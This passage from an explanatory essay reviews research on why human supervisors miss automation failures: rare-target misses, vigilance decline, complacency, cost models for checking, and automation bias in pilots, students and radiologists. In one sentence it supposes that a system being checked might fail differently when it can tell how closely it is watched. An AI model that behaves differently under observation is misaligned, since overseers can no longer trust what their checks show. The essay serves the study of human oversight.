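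So many of the misses in that task were motor errors. Hasty answers explain less in harder searches, where the effect has been more persistent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that several attempts to reduce it have had little success.

Observers may also stop before they have looked at the target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, separated the criterion for calling something a target from the threshold for ending the search. Rarity affects both. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites evidence that in most misses the observer had not inspected the target before answering. The ideal observer in the worked example doesn't make this error because it is assumed to examine every case fully. In practice, examination takes time, and a searcher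 with a queue of bags has some reason to stop sooner when there is probably nothing to find.

The evidence from professionals is less uniform. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. A much higher percentage of the cancers were missed in routine work than in that session. A special reading session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

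By contrast, Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. They suggest that radiologists, who may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, are less prone to hasty answers than people who answer within three seconds. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) also reports no effect, even in novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

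The most extreme figures come from a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rare and common items were different objects, and players had few chances to learn what the rarest ones looked like, so the gap probably reflects lower sensitivity as well as a stricter criterion.

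### What changes during a watch

Observers who report fewer signals in the second hour may have become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity), or they may need stronger evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion). Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute between these explanations to 1963, when Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion had become stricter, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity had fallen.

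A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun showed both the time effect and the rare-target effect. Every two seconds, observers saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. Some observers saw a larger disc in 2% of rows, others in as many as 36%. The rates of correct detections and false alarms were both lower when targets were rarer, and both tended to fall during the session. Sensitivity did not change with time.

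Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman, who went on to lead the 1993 complacency experiment, proposed that the results conflicted because sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. Listening for a slightly louder tone among tones that come every two seconds meets both conditions, but listening for a tone inside a burst of noise does not require remembering earlier bursts.

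A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them, including many where Parasuraman's rule predicted none. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss was an artefact of easy tasks. If an observer already makes almost no false alarms, a stricter criterion reduces correct detections but can barely reduce false alarms, so the usual formula shows a fall in sensitivity even when sensitivity hasn't changed.

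Thomson and colleagues tested whether the measured loss of sensitivity could be an artefact by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included a few names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared only the targets with these tempting words, the criterion still became stricter over time, but sensitivity no longer declined. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier literature. Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss can be an artefact, but think the evidence doesn't justify rejecting a real loss in every kind of task. Lapses of attention make the question harder, because an observer who stops attending for five minutes reports nothing, and in the totals this looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

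A stricter criterion may come from learning. People tend to begin a watch expecting too many signals, and they report accordingly. As the watch goes on with few signals, they lower their expectations and report less. Klein and Feltmate describe a reanalysis of 30 published studies that supports learning as a major cause of the shift. If this is right, part of vigilance decline is the rare-target effect setting in gradually, as observers find out how rare the targets are. Learning can't be the only cause, because a telephone call restored performance without giving the observer any information about how often the clock hand jumps.

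### Tired, bored or elsewhere

Some theories hold that monitoring uses up a limited mental resource faster than the observer can restore it. People do find monitoring stressful and demanding, even when they appear to be doing nothing. These theories also fit the finding that a fast stream of events can make the decline worse. The telephone call is harder to explain this way, because answering a phone gives the observer little rest.

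Theories of under-stimulation hold instead that the task demands too little. In these theories, the brain responds less and less to a repeated event, and the observer becomes less alert. This explains why an interruption helps, and it fits results in animals. Rats show a decline over time, which caffeine, nicotine and amphetamine reversed in one study. Caffeine also reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders. The effect of a fast stream of events is harder to explain, because a faster stream ought to be more stimulating, though defenders can answer that 30 identical tones a minute offer no more variety than 15.

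Mind wandering is a third possible explanation. Observers start thinking about something unrelated to the task and barely process signals that arrive in the meantime. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study in which pilots flew an approach to landing and answered occasional questions about what they were thinking. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots were more inclined to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

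This suggests that daydreaming is linked to complacency. If people daydream because they think the automation can manage without them, a more reliable system should produce more daydreaming. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this prediction with 16 volunteers from their own French aerospace laboratory. Each volunteer watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles for about 50 minutes on each of two days, and pressed a button to avoid a collision when the autopilot chose the wrong side. The autopilot was wrong in 40% of trials on one day and 7% on the other. About every two minutes, a question appeared on a second screen about where the volunteer's attention had been.

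The volunteers reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30% of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. They trusted the better autopilot more, with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 against 2.9, but their minds did not wander measurably more when they supervised it. Their trust ratings also did not predict how often their minds wandered.

A null result from sixteen people can't rule out a modest effect. Gouraud and colleagues also note that complacency may take much longer to develop than one session with novices allows. Still, reliability changed trust without noticeably changing mind wandering, which increased with time on task under both autopilots. At least some mind wandering seems to come from boredom rather than from confidence in the machine.

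Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, has argued that vigilance decline is partly a product of the laboratory task. His objection has some force, because few jobs consist of watching a dot for half an hour with nothing at stake. Researchers have made the tasks even less like real work by adding confidence ratings or extra false alarms so that they can calculate d′. The spider evidence doesn't rule out his explanation, since it also came from an experiment. But Mackworth's research began with submarines that real operators had missed, and much of the later work has taken place in industry. The size of the decline in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to its size in a given control room, but the problem did not originate in the laboratory.

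Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and expect several causes to operate at once. For example, a supervisor on a night shift can be tired, bored and thinking about home.

### One missed sample

In an invented case, a hospital has a machine that photographs blood samples. It sends the images it classifies as abnormal to a specialist and the rest to a technician, who checks that each one is normal. Of 10,000 samples, 100 are abnormal. The machine catches 95 of these and sends the other 5 to the technician as normal. Near the end of her shift, the technician looks at one of those 5 for two seconds and confirms it as normal.

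The hospital might call this complacency, meaning that she had stopped examining the machine's work properly because it had been right for months. If that explanation is correct, she would have looked at the same image for longer, at any time of day, if she had not been given the machine's verdict.

If vigilance decline was the cause, she missed the abnormal sample because she had been looking at blood cells for too long. She would probably have caught it at the start of her shift or just after a break, and would have missed it in the last hour even without a machine involved.

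Or she may have noticed an odd-looking cell and judged it normal. She sees 1,980 normal images for every abnormal one. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, an ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would catch only about one in 400 abnormal images. A miss would have to be 1,980 times as bad as a false alarm for that observer to catch 84% of them. If this explanation is right, she would have missed the sample at any hour, but would have caught it in a training set where half the images were abnormal.

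The diagnoses are hard to separate because the machine contributes to all of them. It gives her a reason to trust it, makes her job monotonous, and removes 95 of the 100 abnormal samples, so her targets are about 20 times rarer. If the hospital bought a better machine and she then missed a larger share of its failures, that alone would not show that she trusted it too much. The 1993 experiment avoided this problem by comparing systems that failed equally often on average.

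Incident investigators often lack such a comparison. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian's 2017 review cites a study of aviation reports in which 77% of the incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance.

The hospital could compare the technician's misses early and late in her shifts, and with and without the machine's result. But if she reads 200 images a day, she sees one of the machine's failures about every ten working days, so collecting 50 failures from early in her shifts and 50 from late would take about four years. The hospital could shorten this by adding known abnormal images to her queue.

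## When checking less is reasonable

The hospital technician looked for two seconds at an image that turned out to be abnormal. But only about one in 2,000 of the images on her screen was abnormal, so two seconds each may be a sensible amount of time. If so, her miss was an expected result of a good policy, and it would be wrong to call her complacent. Neville Moray and the systems engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in general form in 2000.

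### Moray and Inagaki's objection

The argument starts from the limits of attention. A supervisor with several displays can look at only one or two at a time, so checking one takes attention away from the others. Supervisors should therefore look where they are most likely to find a problem, and should rarely check a system that hardly ever fails. Even an ideal supervisor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable system fails, so a missed failure doesn't show that anyone checked too little. To show that, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal supervisor would have checked and find that the real one checked less.

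Most of this is hard to dispute, but how often people check should depend on how serious a failure would be, as well as how likely it is. Pilots confirm before every landing that the wheels are down. They nearly always are, but landing without them can do so much damage that checking is worthwhile.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to the moral tone of the word "complacency". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor design. The Royal Majesty case partly supports them, because the ship's officers could not read the GPS receiver's warnings from the console.

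Their argument also weakens the 1993 flight-simulation experiment. Without a rule for weighing missed engine faults against tracking error, nobody could say how participants should have divided their attention. The results from participants with varying automation show that the others could have caught more failures, but not that this would have justified doing worse on the tracking and fuel tasks.

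### The sampling theorem

Moray and Inagaki proposed the sampling theorem from communications engineering as a standard for how often to check. If a signal contains no frequencies above W cycles per second, sampling it more than 2W times per second is enough to reconstruct it completely. For a gauge whose fastest fluctuations take a minute, looking slightly more often than every 30 seconds is enough, and extra checks add no information. Someone who looks less often may miss a swing altogether.

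An experimenter can calculate this rate before the monitoring begins. The theorem also shows how easily a monitoring job can become too much for one person. Suppose a supervisor has six gauges whose fastest fluctuations each take 20 seconds, so each gauge needs a look every 10 seconds. If a look takes two seconds, including the eye movement, checking all six takes 12 seconds. That is longer than the 10 seconds available, so some misses are inevitable, however hard the supervisor tries.

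But supervisors usually need to know only whether a signal has left its safe range, not to reconstruct it, so they can check a gauge less often when it is far from its limits. The theorem also doesn't account for the effort of checking, and it gives the same checking rate for a trivial gauge and a critical one if both change at the same speed. It doesn't apply to systems that produce separate outputs, such as diagnoses or classified images, because these outputs have no frequency.

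In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to account for the attention that checking takes from other tasks. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among them. In their model, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was. This conflicts with the view that a reliable system should always be checked less, though the result may be particular to that simulation.

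Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, but became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with the view that complacency explained the group's poor monitoring. The improvement does count against the idea that automation's good record gradually makes people careless. But people can improve and still check too little, and this group had the less efficient strategy.

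### Adding effort and value

Researchers call Wickens's formula for where operators look SEEV, after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. It includes two things that the sampling theorem leaves out, the effort of looking and the value of what there is to see. The version given earlier adds expectancy and value together. Another version multiplies them:

P(attention) = a × salience − b × effort + c × (expectancy × value)

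The letters a, b and c are weights. Multiplying the terms instead of adding them makes a big difference for a reliable system, as the earlier invented example of a tracking display and a set of engine gauges shows. With all the weights set to 1, each display scores 9 and gets half of the looks. After a long run without faults, the expectancy for the gauges falls from 3 to 0.5 and their score drops to 1.5. They now get one look in seven, compared with one in three when the terms are added. If expectancy fell to zero, the gauges would get no looks, however important the engines were.

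The product of expectancy and value is also close to what a sensible supervisor should follow, because it resembles the chance of finding something multiplied by how much it matters. A sensible supervisor would also weigh the effort of checking. Salience is different, because a flashing light catches the eye whether or not it means anything, and an ideal supervisor would ignore the flashing unless it carried information. SEEV mainly describes what people do, but without the salience term it can also serve as a rough standard for what they should do.

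Pilots' eye movements fit the model fairly well. In *Attentional Models of Multitask Pilot Performance Using Advanced Display Technology*, Wickens, Goh and colleagues had 12 instrument-rated pilots fly a simulator while watching for other aircraft and reading back radio messages. An expected-value model they had derived from an earlier experiment fitted the pilots' scanning in every condition. In a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between SEEV's predictions and how pilots distributed their attention, so the model accounted for about 72% of the variation.

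This is good evidence that experienced operators don't neglect displays at random, but weaker evidence that they look often enough. A correlation shows that displays with higher predicted shares got more looks, but it would be just as high if the gap between the most and least watched displays were twice what it should be. A scanning policy that works well on ordinary flights can also fail badly on a rare one. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) developed a version of the model to predict when pilots would miss unexpected events that mattered for safety, and tested it using 25 studies of such misses. In that version, low expectancy helps explain both the misses and efficient scanning.

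### The price of a check

For a system that produces separate outputs, the reasoning behind SEEV can be put in terms of costs. A check is worth making when

failure rate × chance that the check catches a failure × loss from an uncaught failure > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong output costs £10,000 if nobody catches it, and a check costs £5 and catches 80% of wrong outputs. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, a check prevents an average loss of £8, so it is worth making. If one in 2,000 is wrong, the average loss prevented is £4, less than the check costs. A check breaks even when one output in 1,600 is wrong. The same calculation works if both the loss and the check are measured in minutes.

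| Failure rate | Policy | Cost of checking per output | Expected loss per output | Total | Undetected failures per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | check everything | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | check nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | check everything | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 2,000 | check nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

An organisation that replaces the worse system with the better one should therefore stop checking. Its total cost falls from 7 to 5 per output, but undetected failures rise from 0.2 to 0.5 per 1,000. An investigator who counted only undetected failures would conclude that the staff had grown careless, although they had switched to the cheapest policy. Without checking, undetected failures would return to 0.2 per 1,000 only when the system improved to one failure in 5,000 outputs.

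By the same arithmetic, the officers of the Royal Majesty were not justified in checking so little. Suppose each hourly comparison of the two position receivers cost $10 of an officer's time and had an 80% chance of catching a bad position. With a loss of $7 million, the comparison was worth making if the chance of a fault that would ground the ship was above about 1 in 560,000 per hour. The ship had one such fault in roughly 30,000 hours of using GPS. One accident is a poor basis for estimating a rate, especially when the accident is the reason for making the estimate. But the true rate would have to be almost 20 times lower than this for the comparison not to be worthwhile.

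*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) shows the same combination of better results and more uncaught errors. In its experiment, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 65% or 90% of the time. People with the better aid decided faster and more accurately overall, partly because its advice was right more often. But they were also more likely to accept its advice when it was wrong.

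Some participants could also see how the aid had calculated its scores, which made its mistakes easier to spot. In the cost model, this makes a check easier or more likely to succeed, so people should check more. The extra information removed the tendency to reject good advice from the worse aid, but not the tendency to accept bad advice from the better one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may have verified the better aid less, and so not used the extra information. Checking less is hard to defend as good policy here, because one output in ten was unreliable and participants had been told to judge on every mission whether the aid's information was accurate.

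### Where the assumptions fail

To use the cost model, a supervisor has to know the system's failure rate, and a good record is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. A supervisor whose checks catch 80% of failures would have to check about 6,000 outputs and find nothing wrong to be reasonably sure that the system fails less than once in 1,600 outputs. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,600, the supervisor would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing wrong in that many checks.

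People often assume something is safe on very little evidence. Aerossurance describes a 2015 near miss involving railway workers near Doncaster, in the north of England. The team had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could safely do it again after lunch. But one safe walk was likely even if the walk was quite dangerous. If a train came close on one walk in 20, a team would still get back without incident 95% of the time.

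A single failure is much more informative than a single success when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails either once in 100 outputs or once in 1,000, and the supervisor thinks the two rates are equally likely. One failure makes the worse rate ten times as likely as the better one, and it would then take about 250 correct outputs to make them equally likely again. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its reliable operation did. Some asymmetry is correct when failures are rare, though it may look like an overreaction to bad news.

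The failure rate also has to stay the same. A supervisor who stops checking won't notice a change unless the losses are visible. In the example with one failure in 2,000, checking one output in ten raises the total cost only from 5 to 5.1, because each check costs 5 and prevents an average loss of 4. If the rate then worsened to one in 100, the supervisor would find the first failure after about 1,250 outputs on average. About 12 failures would have occurred by then, so the warning is slow, but it adds little cost. The table leaves out this benefit because it treats the rate as known.

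Another difficulty is estimating the size of the loss. Suppose that 99 failures in 100 cost 10,000 each but the other costs a million. The average loss is then 19,900, almost double, and checking is worthwhile even if only one output in 2,000 fails. At that rate, the million-cost failure occurs only once in 200,000 outputs, so a supervisor could go a whole career without seeing one and believe that failures cost 10,000. Averages are also a poor guide for anyone who could not survive the worst loss, such as a small firm or a ship's passenger.

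The person who decides whether to check may not bear the full loss from a failure. If a supervisor bears the full cost of a check but only half of the loss, then at one failure in 1,000 a check costs them 5 and saves them 4. They will skip it, which raises the total cost to everyone from 7 to 10 per output. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work Aerossurance discusses, wants investigators to replace the word complacency with a distinction between not perceiving a risk and perceiving it but accepting it. In the model, someone who doesn't perceive the risk has the failure rate or the loss wrong, while someone who accepts it may have both right but count only their own share of the loss. More information might change the behaviour of the first person, but it would do little for the second unless their share of the loss also changed.

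The chance that a check catches a failure can also change. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A more reliable system therefore gives people fewer failures to catch, and can also make them miss a larger share of those that occur. At one failure in 1,000, a check that catches only half of the failures just breaks even. If the catch rate is lower, checking isn't worthwhile under the model, but finding a better way to check may be wiser than stopping. Finally, the model assumes that failures are equally likely whether or not anyone is watching, which may be false if the person or system doing the work can tell how closely it is being checked.

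These problems mostly make the case for checking stronger than the simple calculation suggests, with the falling catch rate as the main exception. But they don't refute Moray and Inagaki's argument. A supervisor who has good evidence that the failure rate is low and stable, knows the losses from missed failures and bears them is right to check rarely, even though they will occasionally miss a failure.

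### Measuring what people left unchecked

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey responded to the objection in 2008 by building a standard into the experiment. They compared the information people looked at with the information they needed, instead of waiting to see whether people missed a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same approach that year in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, and took the idea of a standard for sampling from Moray and Inagaki's work.

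Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended steps to deal with it. Participants then chose a repair order from a menu. To check the diagnosis, they could click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent readings to see its information for ten seconds. Each fault had its own symptoms. Manzey and colleagues note that in a later version of the task, two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses.

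The experimenters could therefore list the readings that each diagnosis required. They scored each participant by the share of those readings he or she opened before ordering the repair, from 0 (no verification) to 1 (complete verification). This avoids the circularity that Merritt and colleagues reported, because the score doesn't depend on whether the aid is wrong.

The 23 engineering students in the analysis had spent a four-hour session practising diagnosing faults by hand. The experimenters had explicitly told them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Even so, they opened an average of only 60% of the necessary readings over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. This figure did not change measurably during the session, and it was similar whether or not the aid had missed faults in training. Students who later accepted a false diagnosis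 had been opening 49% of the readings, compared with 89% for those who caught it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found that people checked the aid's diagnoses too little, although practice with an aid that sometimes gave false diagnoses reduced the problem.

Bahner and colleagues also studied how closely people watched the system when the aid reported no fault. They counted clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training averaged 19, and the rest averaged 14. Because the researchers had no list of necessary readings for this measure, they could tell that one group looked more than the other, but not whether 14 clicks a minute was enough or 19 too few.

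The results clearly show that people skipped information they needed to be sure of the diagnoses. They don't show that being sure was worth the effort, because the standard is complete verification rather than the best balance between time spent checking and time lost to errors. Suppose that opening three readings took six seconds and that a wrong repair order added a minute of controlling the system by hand. Even if complete verification always caught a false diagnosis, it would save time only if more than one diagnosis in ten was false, and in the test one in twelve was. A student who cared only about time could reasonably skip some of the readings, and a payment of €40 for completing the study gave little reason to care about anything else.

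That excuse holds only because the crew is imaginary. On a real spacecraft, a wrong repair to the oxygen supply could do far more harm than wasting a minute, so a few seconds of reading gauges would be worthwhile even if the aid misdiagnosed only one in many thousands of faults.

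## Automation bias: accepting a wrong output despite evidence against it

Some of the students supervising the simulated spacecraft accepted a false diagnosis even though the readings that disproved it were a few clicks away. This is automation bias, using a machine's output in place of other evidence. Skitka and her fellow psychologist Kathleen Mosier named it in the 1990s.

Researchers usually propose three causes of automation bias. First, people like to save effort, and accepting an answer is easier than working one out. Second, they tend to assume the machine's judgement is better than their own. Third, people often put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. A supervisor may do the same with a machine, treating it as a colleague who has taken over part of the responsibility.

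The three causes lead to different predictions. If people are mainly saving effort, they should still check when checking takes almost no effort. If the cause is overestimating the machine, people who think poorly of it should make few errors. If people are sharing responsibility, adding a second person should help less than expected.

### Pilots and a false fire alert

In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where computer displays replace most of the dials. During one flight, an automated alert reported an engine fire and instructed the pilots to shut the engine down. There was no fire, and the other engine instruments did not confirm the alert. Every pilot who received the alert shut down the engine. Yet the same pilots said in interviews that they would not shut down an engine because of such an alert, and would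 reduce its power to idle instead.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This makes the error hard to learn from, because a pilot who recalls supporting evidence has no reason to think he acted on the alert alone, and an investigator who interviews him will hear about a check that never took place.

The pilots had some reason to act on fairly weak evidence of fire, because an engine fire can destroy an aircraft, while an aircraft with a second working engine can usually land safely without the first. But checking the instruments takes seconds, and the pilots' own preferred response would have kept the engine available. The experiment did not compare the alert with a human warning, which is a better reason for caution. Pilots might have done the same if a colleague had shouted "fire", in which case the bias would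 have little to do with automation.

### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka's experiment for NASA had a comparison group. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the published version, by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, and treated its results as a warning about modern cockpit design. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

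The aid made 12 mistakes in 100 events. It failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told participants that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

Skitka reports that people with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while people without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%). Only one participant followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

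Both groups watched the same events for the same length of time, so vigilance decline alone can't explain the difference in omissions. But the rare-target effect may explain some of it, because people with the aid had only six events to spot unprompted, while the others had all 100.

The results support some of the three proposed causes better than others. Checking required only a glance at another part of the screen, yet people still failed to do it, so saving effort can't be the only cause unless even a glance is too much when the hands are busy. Participants also underrated the aid rather than overrating it. They followed its wrong instructions even though they thought it announced only about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

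The evidence for shared responsibility is stronger. Participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and about 0.6 for commissions. But those who thought the aid made them more accurate showed almost the same pattern. Everyone also answered these questions after the flights, so some people may have relied on the aid first and found a reason later.

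In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether another person would help. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with one acting as co-pilot. On average, participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs did not do measurably better than the individuals. Each may have relied on the other (social loafing), or both may have relied on the same aid. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, so they could not watch the screen all the time.

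### Not looking, or looking without noticing

People may follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and give it too little weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave people both pieces of evidence in writing. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft that had just made a loud bang. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, while the gauges pointed to engine 2. The students made 18 choices, in which the stated reliability of each source and the level of risk varied.

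Students' choices averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. In a similar study about a car's warning system, the average was −0.01. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't check other sources, rather than because they discount what those sources show.

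That conclusion goes a little too far. The written scenario told the students that the two sources disagreed, but a supervisor at a console has to notice the disagreement himself, and he may look straight at the contrary reading without taking it in.

Manzey and colleagues found signs of this in the simulated spacecraft. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand. One group of 14 then continued by hand, while three groups of 14 each used a different version of a diagnostic aid. The simplest version named the fault, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. In the main session, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

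Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The version of the aid made no measurable difference, with five, six and seven students accepting the wrong answer in the three groups. With only 14 students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. An earlier experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, did find that wrong information harmed performance more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing.

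The students still checked, opening an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed, and 11 of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all of them. Those 11 ordered the wrong repair even though the readings on their screens disproved the diagnosis.

The time students spent on each reading helps explain this. Those who caught the error took longer than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit. Those who missed it took the same time as usual, which suggests that they did not notice the contradiction. Noticing it and then explaining it away would probably have slowed them down too.

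In a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated aid, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the other five, four could not correctly report what they had looked at, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

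Three of the four who misreported said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's false diagnosis implied. The flow had been much too low. Like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire, they reported evidence that would have been there if the machine had been right.

Across the two experiments, 29 students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Of these, 13 had checked incompletely and 16 had opened everything they needed. Manzey and colleagues call the second pattern "looking-but-not-seeing". A faulty memory doesn't quite prove it, since a student might notice a reading, accept the diagnosis and later misremember the reading as fitting the diagnosis. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling their readings, and the timing in the first experiment doesn't depend on memory. Inattention is therefore the more likely explanation, although only five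 of the 16 students answered questions about what they had seen.

### Where automation bias meets complacency

Both patterns resemble complacency. The students who left readings unopened were checking too little. Those who opened the readings but didn't take them in resemble the participants in the earlier flight simulation who missed engine faults on gauges placed directly over their tracking display. In each case, attention had shifted away from the evidence, even if people were still looking at it. This is why Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and most automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift of attention.

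Complacency and automation bias are still different. A person can be complacent about a system that gives no advice, such as an autopilot holding a steady course, but can only make a commission error by following an output. A person can also show automation bias while paying full attention. The one student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid had checked thoroughly but still made a bad decision.

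The difference matters for measuring and correcting the problem. Bahner and colleagues measured complacency by the share of necessary readings a person opened, so someone who opened them all and noticed nothing would get a perfect score. In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every necessary reading, and an employer who counted clicks would have found nothing wrong with their work.

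A long run of correct answers did not clearly make the bias worse either. In the second experiment, some students saw five correct diagnoses before the aid's first failure and others saw 20. Six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after the short run, and three of 22 after the long one. If anything, this is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce, but the numbers are too small to say more. Having already seen the aid fail made a clearer difference. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

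People also checked less when checking was harder. In the first experiment, students made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91% for the most complex, which required them to adjust the system and watch what happened. The group with the most automated aid was especially likely to skip these adjustments. These results fit the effort explanation better than Skitka's do.

### Mammograms

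Medical images provide a harder test because they are often ambiguous even to experts. Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. One group of professional readers examined a set of films with the computer's marks, and a different group examined the same films without them. Among the cancers that the computer had failed to mark, readers with the aid detected 21%, compared with 46% for readers without it.

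These readers may have treated a missing mark as evidence against cancer, which is reasonable up to a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer marks 90% of films with cancer and 50% of films without. Films with cancer would then go unmarked only a fifth as often as films without, and a sensible reader would need stronger signs before recalling a patient whose film was unmarked. But the experimenters had chosen an unusually large number of cancers that the computer missed, so readers who relied on missing marks as much as they should in a normal clinic would have relied on them far too much here. The fall from 46% to 21% shows how much the marks influenced readers, but it probably overstates the harm they would do in routine screening.

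Wrong advice appeared to have an even larger effect in an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to make the product seem credible, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

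The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestion was wrong, but even they misrated more than half of those mammograms.

These figures compare accuracy after right advice with accuracy after wrong advice, without a baseline for no advice. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 75% correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions caused nearly all of the drop. If they would have rated only 50% correctly, much of the drop comes from losing the benefit of right suggestions. An aid that errs 12 times in 40 is also much less accurate than one a hospital should buy.

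Another simulated diagnosis study, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline of accuracy without AI help. Among 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct ones multiplied the chance of an accurate decision by ten. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. If so, a 50% chance of an accurate decision would rise to about 91%.

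### Doctors and language models

A mammography aid marks a place on a film, but a language model can suggest a diagnosis and give a fluent argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such confident language makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, but reports no study that tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* criticizes researchers for mostly measuring whether the models' diagnoses are right and neglecting how the explanations affect doctors.

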